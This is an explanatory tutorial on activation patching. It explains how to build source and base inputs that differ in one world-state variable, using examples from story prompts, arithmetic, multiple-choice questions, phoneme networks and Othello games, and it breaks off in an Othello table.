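# Building source and base inputs that differ in one world-state variable

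## What is a source and base pair, and what is it used to test?

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network's internal computation affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and then writes those numbers over the corresponding ones while the network processes a second input. The first input is the *source*, and the second is the *base*. The copying is a *transplant*, which many researchers call an interchange intervention.

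One use of transplants is to test whether a network relies on an internal record of the situation its input describes. A language model partway through a story about a coin may hold a record of which box the coin is in, and a network trained on chess games may hold a record of the board. A fact about the situation that can take several values, such as the coin's location, is a *world-state variable*. Suppose the source and base describe situations that differ in only one such variable. If the transplant changes the network's answer to the one that the new value calls for, the copied numbers probably carried the variable, and the network relied on them. Most of the work of building pairs goes into making sure that nothing else differs, which is hard.

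### What a transplant copies

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises it. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*.

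Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, revise by addition. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. Attn_k is the update from the layer's attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and MLP_k is the update from a second component that works on each position separately. The running total is the *residual stream*. Every component takes its input from this total and adds its output to it, so overwriting the residual stream at one point replaces everything the network has computed at that position so far.

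The *patch site* is the layer and token position that a researcher overwrites. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the overwrite can affect only later layers, at its own position and the positions after it. The rest of the run is unchanged from the base run, and later layers can still use the base input's version of a fact from an earlier position.

### Readable is different from used

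An easier way to look for a record of the board or the box is to train a *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the fact from the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

Even if a probe can read a variable from a network's activations, the network may not use that variable. The probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and see whether the probe learns those too, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. But even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present.

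In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, for example, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small chess models and fitted each with a linear probe for the board. For a model trained to predict the next token in 16 million human games, the probe correctly identified the contents of 97% of squares. Empty squares are easy to identify, so they also measured accuracy on only the squares where a piece stood or the probe predicted one, which was 92%. They then looked for a link between the probe's board and the model's moves and found very little. The changes to the final layer that would most affect the probe's error were almost perpendicular to those that would most affect the error in the predicted move. They also had an opponent steer games towards positions where the probe did badly. When the model replied with an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's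 board only 19% of the time.

This is strong evidence about the final layer, where the probes were, but weaker evidence about the whole network, because an earlier layer could have used the board and left traces of it in the final layer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened on a model to test more directly whether it uses the information a probe finds. They took a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split its direction into many smaller components, or features. Some features mattered only to the probe, while others mattered to both the probe and the model's True/False answer. Removing the probe-only features flipped 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing the shared features flipped 13% to 27%, depending on how many they removed.

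Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a wider gap in the Pythia family of language models. A probe could extract the target variable after 1,000 training steps at every model size. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes. Pushing along one direction is a weak test, as Xun acknowledges, because the network may use the variable along a different direction from the one the probe found.

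Sometimes a model uses the same record that a probe can read. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports on a model that fills a grid with digits under row, column and box constraints. The experimenters took 300 grids, each paired with the same grid one move later, and copied across only the parts of the activations from which a probe could read the new digit's position. The model's first choice of move changed in 99% of cases. Probe accuracy alone could not have distinguished this model from the chess models, so the intervention was necessary.

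### The three runs

Take a two-sentence text as the base:

"The red box holds a coin. Ana opens the red box and finds a"

A competent model continues with "coin". The source is the same text with one word changed:

"The red box holds a key. Ana opens the red box and finds a"

Here the continuation is "key". The variable under test is the contents of the red box.

Before running anything, the researcher writes down the *hybrid prediction*, which is the output to expect if the base keeps its whole state except for one variable, which takes its value from the source. *PLOT* (2026) writes this as C(x_b; do(Z ← Z(x_s))). C is the hypothesised account of how the task works, x_b and x_s are the base and the source, and "do" means that the variable Z receives the source's value and everything downstream of it is recomputed. In the example, Ana still opens the red box, but the box now holds a key,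 so the hybrid prediction is "key".

1. In the source run, the network processes the key story. The researcher saves the activation at the patch site, say the residual stream at layer 12 on the full stop after the first sentence, and checks that the network does answer "key".
2. In the base run, the network processes the coin story undisturbed. The researcher checks that it answers "coin".
3. In the patched base run, the network processes the coin story again. At layer 12, on the same full stop, the researcher replaces the activation with the saved one and lets the run continue.

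If the output is now "key", as predicted, the saved vector carried the contents of the box and later layers used it. If the output is still "coin", the vector at that site was not enough to change the answer. Later layers may have used the word "coin" itself, which the transplant did not change. If the output is some third word, the transplant disturbed the run without transferring the variable. Writing the prediction down first matters because otherwise almost any change could pass for a success.

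In the coin pair, the hybrid prediction is the same as the source's own answer, so "key" could mean that the transplant moved the contents of the box or merely the next word to say. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example that avoids this problem. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. In their base, the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square. In their source, the first pair is a square and a triangle and the second is two triangles. Only one pair matches in each input, so both answers are False. If the source's value for whether the first pair matches is put into the base, neither pair matches and the hybrid prediction is True. Copying the source's answer can't produce this result. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to solve the task in this way,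 and its outputs agree with the hybrid predictions throughout.

The choice of site matters as much as the choice of pair. In the coin story, transplants at two sites are certain to succeed but uninformative. Overwriting the word "coin" before the first layer is equivalent to editing the text, and overwriting the last token after the last layer is equivalent to pasting in the source's output. The informative sites lie between these, and researchers usually try many of them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does this for rhyming text. In the model Gemma-3-27B, transplants at the last word of a line were highly effective in early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Over the same layers, transplants at the following line break became effective, and at layer 33 they produced the other text's rhyme 63% of the time. Testing only one of the two positions would not have shown that the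 effective site changed from the last word to the line break.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the share of pairs for which the patched run yields the hybrid prediction, usually called *interchange intervention accuracy*. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), patching at the position where the model makes its prediction gave an accuracy of 0 in layers 0 to 2 and between 0.92 and 0.98 at the best layer in the larger models.

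A share counts each pair as a hit or a miss, so it hides partial effects. The *logit difference* is the usual way to measure them. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting its scores into probabilities. For the coin story, the logit difference is M = logit("key") − logit("coin"), which is negative when the model prefers "coin". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that they trust this measure most when measures disagree. A transformer's components add their outputs to the residual stream, and their effects on the logit difference are also roughly additive. Effects on probabilities are not, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can, by the paper's estimate, raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

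Margins vary in size from pair to pair, so researchers often rescale them into a *normalised restoration* score:

R = (M_patched − M_base) / (M_source − M_base)

A score of 0 means the transplant did not change the margin, and 1 means it moved the margin to the source's value. Suppose the margin is −2 in the base run, +3 in the source run and +1.5 in the patched run. Then R = (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. The model now ranks "key" higher, so the pair also counts as a full hit in the share. If the patched margin were −0.5, R would be 0.3 and the pair would count as a miss.

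R can mislead in two ways. First, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can rise because the patch lowers the old answer's logit without raising the new one's. In the example, a patch that wiped out the model's preference would bring the margin to 0 and give an R of 0.4, even though it transferred no information about a key. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this. Second, R's denominator can be close to zero. In the shapes example, both inputs give False, so M_source and M_base may be nearly equal and R can take almost any value. The share of hybrid predictions is the measure to use there.

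### Other names for the same two inputs

Terminology varies between papers. "Source" and "base" come from Geiger and colleagues. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of tic-tac-toe, uses "donor board" and "receiver board" instead, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls the source the "counterfactual input". *CAuSE* (2025) is the easiest to misread because it reverses the usual terms, so its "base" supplies the activation and its "source" is the run that receives it.

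| Work | Input whose run changes (base) | Input that supplies activations (source) |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | base | source |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | destination | source |
| Lincroft and colleagues | target | source |
| *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* | receiver | donor |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | input *o* | counterfactual input |
| *Where's the Plan?* | clean | corrupted |
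| *CAuSE* | source | base |

### Two directions

The "clean" input is the one on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and the "corrupted" input is an altered version of it. Either can be the source, so these terms don't specify which input supplies the activations.

*Noising* means putting corrupted activations into a clean run to find which activations the behaviour needs, because replacing those breaks it. *Denoising* means putting clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones are enough to restore the behaviour. If the coin story is the clean input, the three runs above were noising, and swapping the stories' roles would give denoising. Neither story is damaged, so the labels are arbitrary for a pair like this. The two experiments are still distinct and can give different results, for instance when the network has a backup route to the same answer.

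Denoising shows only that an activation is enough to restore the behaviour while the rest of the network processes a very similar text. Barez and colleagues reserve "sufficiency" for a harder test, in which every component outside the chosen set is set to a reference value.

### The second prompt decides the question

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations behind that answer carry the information that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Setting some activations to zero would disturb all of this information, while transplanting activations from another prompt disturbs only what differs between the two prompts.

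If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", the transplant locates the parts of the model that process the landmark and recall its location. If it is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and the transplant locates the parts that represent the language. A third pair names the Colosseum in both prompts, but one prompt asks for its city and the other for its country. Transplants between these two locate the parts that determine which attribute of the landmark the model recalls. Transplanting a component that handles only what both prompts share will have no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on that component. For example, the Louvre pair can't reveal a component that represents that the answer should be a place.

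In the coin story, changing "coin" to "key" likewise tests the contents of the box. In a longer story with a second box, changing which box Ana opens would test her choice instead, with the same base and patch site. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using such small changes to explore what a component tracks, and a wide range of changes to confirm an explanation of the whole mechanism.

A pair also tests any unintended differences between its two prompts. The Italian prompt changes every word along with the language. Even the Louvre prompt may change more than the landmark. If "Louvre" takes fewer than the four tokens that Llama uses for "Colosseum", every later word sits at a different position in the two runs, so a transplant from the sixth token of one to the sixth token of the other copies between different words.

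## What does it take for two inputs to differ in exactly one state variable?

The Colosseum and Louvre prompts name different landmarks, and they may also split into different numbers of tokens. The landmark is part of what the text describes, while the token count is part of how the text is written. To keep these apart, write an input as

x = g(s, n).

The *state* s is the set of facts that the input describes, such as where the coin is. The *surface form* n is everything else about the input, including its wording, sentence order, token count and token positions. The function g turns s and n into text, as filling in a template does.

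The base is then g(s_b, n_b) and the source is g(s_s, n_s). If Z is the variable under test, the *hybrid state* s_h is the base's state with Z set to the value it has in the source. In the strictest sense, the two inputs differ in exactly one state variable if they meet three requirements:

1. The states s_b and s_s agree on every variable except Z.
2. The surface forms are the same, so n_b = n_s.
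3. The hybrid state s_h is possible under the rules of the situation.

A source that meets the first requirement also meets the third, because s_h is then s_s. The third matters separately when the rules tie variables together so that no legitimate source differs in Z alone, or when the researcher deliberately lets the source differ in other ways too.

No pair of texts can meet the second requirement perfectly, since some word has to change for the state to change. Researchers instead aim for texts that match token for token outside the edit. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged prompts, uses four kinds of damage. Two of them, dropping material and inserting distractors, change the token count, so the study limits its transplants to replaced words and misspellings. It also discards any example whose two versions still differ in length.

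Researchers can also hold the set of possible answers fixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of" and follows both with the same list of countries to choose from, so France and Italy are available as answers in both runs.

### One variable under which description?

Take this text as the base:

"Box 1 is in the shed. Box 2 is in the office. Box 3 is in the garden. The coin is in Box 2. To fetch the coin, go to the"

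Changing "The coin is in Box 2" to "The coin is in Box 3" can change one state variable or two, depending on how the state is described. If the description has a variable for the coin's location, only that variable changes. If it has a variable for the contents of each box, two change, because Box 2 loses a coin and Box 3 gains one.

The choice of description also affects which hybrids are possible. Setting the coin's location to Box 3 gives an ordinary state. Setting only the contents of Box 3 to "coin" gives a state with two coins, and setting only the contents of Box 2 to "nothing" gives a state with none. Neither of these last two states is possible in a story with exactly one coin, and the question has no single correct answer in either.

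The phrase "differs in one variable" is incomplete without a list of the variables. Geiger and colleagues call such a list, together with the values each variable can take, a *signature*. They also separate *input variables*, which depend on no other variable, from those that the model of the task computes. Only input variables can differ one at a time. Moving the coin also changes the answer, which depends on the coin's location, but the pair still counts as differing in one variable.

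Whether two inputs differ in exactly one variable can depend on how the state is described. For example, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers, X + Y + Z, and asked what each layer stores. A layer might still hold three separate numbers, or it might hold X + Y and a separate Z, or only the total.

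Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 3 + 4, so that only X differs. The patched run should give 12 whether the transplant moves X (5 + 3 + 4), the partial sum X + Y (8 + 4) or the total, so this pair can't show which of the three quantities the layer holds. With 5 + 1 + 7 as the source, the predicted results are 12 for X, 10 for X + Y and 13 for the total.

Pîslar and colleagues found that the separate numbers fitted the results well up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the total did. In between, X + Y and Z did better than the other partial accounts, but neither was fully accurate. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but because the total is the answer, this shows only that the replaced part of the activations was enough to determine the output.

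### When the hybrid state is impossible

Sometimes the rules of a domain don't allow a one-variable change. In the board game Othello, flipping one disc in a legal position can produce a board that no sequence of legal moves reaches.

The problem also arises for any variable the network has to compute. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables and mechanisms in language models, includes the carry in two-digit addition. In one pair, the base is 17 + 25, which carries a 1 from the ones column and gives 42, and the source is 30 + 47, which carries nothing. If the transplant moves only the carry, the patched run should output 32, because the ones digit stays 2 and the tens digits are added without the extra 1.

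No input matches this hybrid, because 7 and 5 in the ones column always produce a carry. The prediction is still exact, since the rule for the tens column gives an answer for either value of the carry. But the test assumes that later layers use the carry from the patch site rather than recompute it from the digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists as one limit of patching that the transplanted value may be incompatible with its new context.

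There is some evidence on how much harm an odd hybrid does. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that reads a word as a sequence of phonemes (speech sounds), compresses it into one vector and then repeats the word. They edited the vector to replace a single phoneme, and counted an edit as successful only if the network produced the whole edited word.

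Because they chose the new phonemes at random, many of the edited words could not occur in English. Their best method succeeded on 72% of all the edited words, and on 87% when they left out words containing a run of three phonemes that never occurs in the training words. They had already checked that the network could repeat every edited word when given it as ordinary input, so the failures weren't due to a general inability to pronounce strange words. A researcher who ignored whether the words were possible in English would have blamed the edit for some failures that were related to the hybrid.

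### Why the cleanest source can't rule out copying

In the coin example, the *minimal source* is the base with the coin moved to Box 3 and nothing else changed. A model given this source answers "garden". The hybrid prediction is also "garden", because once the coin in the base is moved to Box 3, Ana or anyone else would go to the garden, where Box 3 is.

So, as in the coin-and-key story, when a patched run produces "garden", the patch could have transferred either the coin's location or the next word to say.

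This isn't bad luck with the example. If the source differs from the base only in Z and the surface form is the same, then s_h = s_s and n_b = n_s, so

g(s_h, n_b) = g(s_s, n_s).

The source text itself describes the hybrid. So if a pair meets all three requirements and the model answers correctly, the hybrid prediction always equals the source's own answer. Such pairs isolate a variable best, but they can't be used to distinguish moving the variable from copying its consequences.

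To separate the explanations, the source has to break the first requirement. Swap the shed and the garden as well:

"Box 1 is in the garden. Box 2 is in the office. Box 3 is in the shed. The coin is in Box 3. To fetch the coin, go to the"

The source's answer is now "shed". The hybrid prediction is still "garden", because only the coin's location comes from the source, and the base's Box 3 is in the garden. If the patched run gives "shed", it has copied the source's answer. If it gives "garden", it has combined the source's coin location with the base's map to produce an answer that neither the source run nor the base run gives without patching.

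A further rival remains. Box 3 is also the third box in the list, so "garden" could mean that the transplant moved the number 3 or that it moved the position "third in the list". A source that lists the boxes in a different order deals with this:

"Box 3 is in the kitchen. Box 2 is in the office. Box 1 is in the garden. The coin is in Box 3. To fetch the coin, go to the"

Here the coin's box is listed first. If the transplant carries the box's position in the list, the patched run should go to the first box in the base, which is in the shed.

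| Source | Output if the answer is copied | Output if the box number moves | Output if the list position moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in Box 3, nothing else changed | garden | garden | garden |
| Shed and garden also swapped | shed | garden | garden |
| Boxes also reordered, Box 3 in the kitchen | kitchen | garden | shed |

In every row, a transplant that does nothing leaves the answer at "office".

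*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applies the same idea to a multimodal model that tracks a quantity through two actions. In one pair, the base has a value of 2 after the first action, and the second action adds 3, so the answer should be 5. The source has a value of 12 after the first action and a final answer of 11. If the transplant moves the intermediate value, the base's answer should change to 12 + 3 = 15, which differs from both original answers.

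None of the 384 transplants, across 16 such pairs and a range of patch sites, produced the hybrid answer. Thirteen changed the model's answer, and on average the base's correct answer became less likely. So the transplants disturbed the run but didn't move the value as the hypothesis predicted. If the source's second action had also added 3, a copied answer would have been mistaken for a moved value.

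### Two ways to design a set of pairs

These examples use two kinds of design. The researcher either changes only one thing (a *fixed design*) or changes many things at once, arranging them so that rival explanations predict different outputs (a *varied design*).

In a language model that reads from left to right, the fixed design makes the two runs identical before the edited token, and the edit causes every later difference. So if a transplant changes the answer, a difference in topic, length or sentence structure can't be the reason. But the design doesn't separate the state variable from the edit's other effects. The transplanted vector might carry the answer itself, or only the identity of the edited word, such as "the token here was 3" when 2 is changed to 3.

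A varied design controls for rival explanations if the researcher has thought of them and their predictions differ. But the transplanted vector then carries many differences. If the patched run does not give the hybrid answer, the site may not hold the variable, or it may also hold other facts that interfere. Successes are therefore easier to interpret than with a minimal pair, but failures are harder.

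Mueller and colleagues use both kinds of change in their multiple-choice task. One question includes the fact that salmon meat is pink, followed by four options for its colour: A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink. They hypothesise that the model first finds the position of the correct option, here fourth, and then retrieves the letter at that position, D. A transplant might carry over the position or the letter, and the table shows what each would produce with three of their sources.

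| Change in the source | Source's own answer | Output if the position moves | Output if the letter moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C |
| Letters become E, Z, F, L | L | D | L |
| Both | F | C | F |

When only the position differs, the two hypotheses predict the same output. When only the letters differ, they predict different outputs, but transplanting the position should leave the answer at D, as would a transplant with no effect. Only the source that differs in both position and letters gives a different output for each possibility.

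With these sources, replacing the whole activation vector in the model Gemma-2-2B moved the letter in 100% of cases at the best layer and the position in 77%. Averaged over layers, the figures were 61% and 44%. Mueller and colleagues attribute the low averages to the whole vector containing both variables. They also used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions of the vector to replace and leaves the rest unchanged. It moved the position in 93% of cases at its best layer and 77% on average. Pairs in which only the position changed could not have shown this contrast, because copying the letter would have counted as moving the position.

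Varied sources also have the practical drawback that models answer them less accurately. Gemma-2-2B answered all the original test questions correctly, but only 70% of those with random letters and 74% of those with random letters and a new answer position. For the smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B, accuracy fell from 100% to 52% and 60%. Mueller and colleagues drop any pair in which the model gets either input wrong, so a varied design loses more pairs and keeps the ones that are easiest for the model.

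Their addition task mixes the two approaches. Half of the sources are random sums, and the other half change the carry but hold much of the rest fixed. For example, the base 17 + 75 and the source 11 + 71 have the same tens digits, but only the base has a carry. The hybrid answer keeps the base's 2 in the ones column and adds 1 + 7 without a carry in the tens column, giving 82. But 11 + 71 is also 82, so in this pair copying the source's answer would look the same as moving the carry.

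The random sums mostly avoid that problem, but two random sums have the same carry about half the time, and then the hybrid prediction is the base's own answer. A transplant that did nothing would therefore be right on about half of the random pairs, or a quarter of the whole set. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, replaced random directions as a check and got 26% with both models they tried on this task. A score of 35% or 40% should be compared with that floor of about 25%, not with zero.

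### Leaving the other differences to chance

Drawing sources at random is one way to vary everything else, but it wastes many pairs. In the coin story there are 6 ways to assign the three places to the boxes and 3 places for the coin, so there are 18 possible sources. In 6 of them, the coin is in Box 2 as in the base, so the hybrid prediction is the same as the base's answer. In another 4, the hybrid prediction is the same as the source's answer, as with the minimal source. Only the remaining 8 (44%) can support the intended conclusion, because in them a correct hybrid answer differs from both the base's answer and the source's. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can also leave out the settings that matter most.

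Researchers can instead decide which parts of the source to match and randomise only the rest. Momeni and colleagues did this in the phoneme study when they tested whether each position in a word has its own part of the network's vector. If it does, copying the part for one position from another word's vector should replace the phoneme at that position and leave the others unchanged.

Their example turns "plant" (P L AE N T) into P L IH N T by replacing the third phoneme. As the source they used "crisp" (K R IH S P), which has the right phoneme in third place and differs from the target everywhere else. If the edit copies too much, it also brings in other phonemes from "crisp" and the output is wrong. The minimal source, P L IH N T itself, would hide this error, because a vector computed on it contains the whole target word and an edit that copied too much would still succeed.

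They also tested a version in which each part of the vector covers two neighbouring positions. Replacing the third phoneme then means replacing two parts, the one for positions two and three and the one for positions three and four. The source has to match the target at all three positions, so they used F L IH N CH ("flinch"), which matches it on L IH N and nowhere else.

| Hypothesis | Base | Source | Target |
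|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the vector per position | P L AE N T | K R IH S P | P L IH N T |
| One part per pair of neighbouring positions | P L AE N T | F L IH N CH | P L IH N T |

When the target was not a real word, the single-position version never succeeded and the two-position version succeeded 17% of the time. With real words, they succeeded 10% and 23% of the time. An alternative method, which adds a vector for the new phoneme and subtracts one for the old, succeeded 72% and 93% of the time. That method receives only the position and the two phonemes, not the rest of the target word. Using the minimal source would have favoured the copying method in this comparison, because that source contains the answer.

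The low scores are evidence against separate slots for each position in this network. They are weaker evidence against such slots in other networks, because Momeni and colleagues studied only one small network and note that size may matter.

Muratore and Mathis tested how carefully each source needs to be matched to its base in the multiple-choice task. They trained a method to find the directions that carry the position of the right option in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and then shuffled which source went with which base in the training pairs. Accuracy fell by 1.34 points when the training target was the correct hybrid answer, and by only 0.07 points when it was the model's own distribution over the options in the source. Drawing sources only from the 108 questions that also served as bases lowered accuracy by a further 5.63 points.

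Variety among the sources therefore mattered more than the exact pairing. This makes sense for a task in which any two questions have a well-defined hybrid. In their example, the base's options are labeled X, C, P and A, and the source's are labeled K, B, Q and D. If the source's right answer is fourth, the hybrid answer is A and the source's own answer is D. But the result is about training pairs. The rival explanations must still predict different outputs for the pairs used in scoring.

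Muratore and Mathis also changed the surface form on only one side. When the source had digits as labels and the base had the original letters, the base took on the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs. With digits in the base and letters in the source, it did so in only 45% to 49%, even though the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. They interpret these results to mean that the model stores the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but doesn't rely on it alone when it has to answer with a digit. This difference would not have shown up if every input had used letters.

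### How far the counterfactual input defines the task

Mueller and colleagues call the source the *counterfactual input* and, following earlier work by Miller and colleagues, argue that it largely defines the task. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a later study of multiple-choice answering, makes the same point and uses two kinds of source, one that changes the correct option's symbol and one that changes its content.

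Their main illustration is *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. In one example, Nick and John have been at a car dealership together, and the text breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to". The right name is John. MIB contains eight kinds of source for this sentence, including these:

- "John offered a nail to" replaces the last clause, so the right answer becomes Nick.
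- The first clause lists John before Nick, which changes the order of the names but leaves the right answer as John.
- Two new names, Max and Fred, replace Nick and John throughout.
- A third person, Bob, makes the offer, so the sentence has no single right answer.

Mueller and colleagues argue that replacing a name in the source with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one. That task differs both from choosing between the two people in the sentence and from producing the right name.

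Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already found that results on this task depend on which words the source changes. Earlier work had identified three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the person making the offer, they found at most one of the three by transplanting activations. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, they found all three with almost all of their methods. Their explanation is that the first change alters which name is right, while the second alters the names and so reveals where the model processes them.

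For this reason, MIB fixes which source goes with which base, so that teams comparing methods test them on the same pairs. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) kept these pairings in their open competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

Fixing the pairs makes results comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the pairs test the right question. A method could do well on MIB's carry pairs and badly on a set of pairs that separates carrying from copying more often.

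### Building a source or adding noise

All of these designs need a second text, but an older alternative uses only one and adds random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Meng and colleagues introduced this in 2022 as *causal tracing*. It is a form of denoising, with the intact text as the source and the noised one as the base.

Adding noise takes the input outside the range of g in x = g(s, n). No sentence about a landmark produces the noisy vectors, so the damaged input has no state and no right answer. The researcher can test whether a transplant restores "Paris", but not whether it changes one variable from a known value to another. Pîslar and colleagues argue for taking activations from a real second input for this reason, since the input and the model of the task together determine what those activations should mean.

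Zhang and Nanda compared noise with *token replacement* on two main tasks. In token replacement, the researcher swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

The first was recalling facts. They built 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL and transplanted the output of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which had been evidence that the middle layers retrieve facts. The peak was much weaker with token replacement. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they transplanted at once.

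The second task was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 500 prompts. Noise and token replacement picked out different sets of attention heads as important. To see why, Zhang and Nanda looked at the heads that copy the right name. On intact prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With token replacement, they behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles swapped. With noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21.

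Noise also made the model harder to repair. Zhang and Nanda restored a group of earlier heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the wrong name. This fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement, with a normalised score of 1.04, but reached only 0.49 after noise. They interpret this to mean that noise not only removes the relevant fact but also puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, where some of its usual mechanisms stop working.

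They describe this evidence as tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since token replacement gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. They advise using token replacement wherever possible and considering noise when no similar token exists or the tokens can't be aligned.

Later work has largely followed this advice. Every evaluation in MIB uses activations from real second inputs. Mueller and colleagues also compared real second inputs with another substitute, the average activation over many inputs. For one method on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with real second inputs had an error of 0.03, against 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours real inputs, because the benchmark also uses them to score the circuits. The 2025 competition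 kept the rule of using real second inputs, and in 2026 Lincroft and colleagues still used the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum to introduce the method to newcomers.

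## How are pairs built from board games?

Board games make the requirements for a clean pair easier to meet because the state of a game is exact. A short program can work out the board from the moves, count the squares on which two boards differ, and list the legal moves on any board, including a hybrid one, so the researcher never has to judge what the right answer would be.

The difficulty that remains depends on what the network takes as input.

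### Move lists and boards

Some game-playing networks receive only a list of moves. These include the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity probed and Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue games of Othello with legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Other networks receive the board itself. In the transformer version of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, each of the 64 squares has its own position in the network, as each token does in a language model.

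If the input is a board, the researcher can remove a pawn from one square and leave the other 63 unchanged. With a list of moves, the researcher can change the board only by editing moves, and one edit can change several squares and make later moves illegal. For example, in the chess opening 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4, changing White's first move to d4 changes four squares (d2, d4, e2 and e4) and makes the bishop move illegal, because the pawn on e2 now blocks the way. Changing the first move to e3 affects only e3 and e4, and the bishop can still go to c4.

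Move-list networks are useful for research on world states because their input doesn't include the board, so the network must have computed any record of the board it contains. Leela's input does include the board, so studies of Leela focus on facts it has to compute, such as which moves will come next.

### One edited move in the Othello opening

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. White starts with discs on d4 and e5, Black with discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. Black has four possible opening moves, and the table shows three of them.

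| Black's first move | Disc it flips | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards | White's legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | d4 | d3, d4, d5, e4 | e5 | c3, c5, e3 |
| c4 | d4 | c4, d4, d5, e4 | e5 | c3, c5, e3 |
| f5 | e5 | d5, e4, e5, f5 | d4 | d6, f4, f6 |

The moves d3 and c4 both flip the disc on d4, so the resulting boards differ only on d3 and c4. The moves d3 and f5 flip different discs, so the resulting boards differ on four squares: d3, f5, d4 and e5.

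The closer pair is useless at this point in the game because White has the same three replies on both boards, so a transplant between them should change nothing, whether or not the network tracks the board. The pair becomes useful one move later if White answers c3 in both games. The boards still differ only on d3 and c4, but Black's legal moves are now b3, c4, e6 and f5 in one game and c2, d3, e6 and f5 in the other. Both move lists also end with c3, so a difference in the last token can't explain the result.

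The pair with f5 can't be extended this way, because White's reply c3 is illegal after f5, as is every other reply that was legal after d3. A researcher who edits the first move of a long game will often have to replace many of the later moves, and each replacement changes more squares.

(Li and colleagues' model uses a mirrored starting position, in which the four openings are c5, d6, e3 and f4. To use the games in this section with it, replace each row number r with 9 − r.)

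### Two games that differ on one square

Each move in Othello puts one disc on an empty square, and no disc ever leaves the board, so a game of N moves without passes ends with 4 + N discs. If two such games of equal length lead to boards that differ on exactly one square, that square must hold a disc of a different colour on each board. If it were empty on one board, the two boards would have different numbers of discs.

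In Othello, a player with no legal move has to pass. Li and colleagues' vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four, and none for a pass. Two lists with the same number of tokens therefore fill the same number of squares, even if one game included a pass. But a pass in only one of the games can change whose turn it is, and therefore which moves are legal all over the board, so it is safer to leave out games with passes.

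One-square pairs do exist, even very early in the game:

| Moves | Disc on d4 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| d3 e3 f5 c3 c2 (base) | black | c1, c5, e6, f6 |
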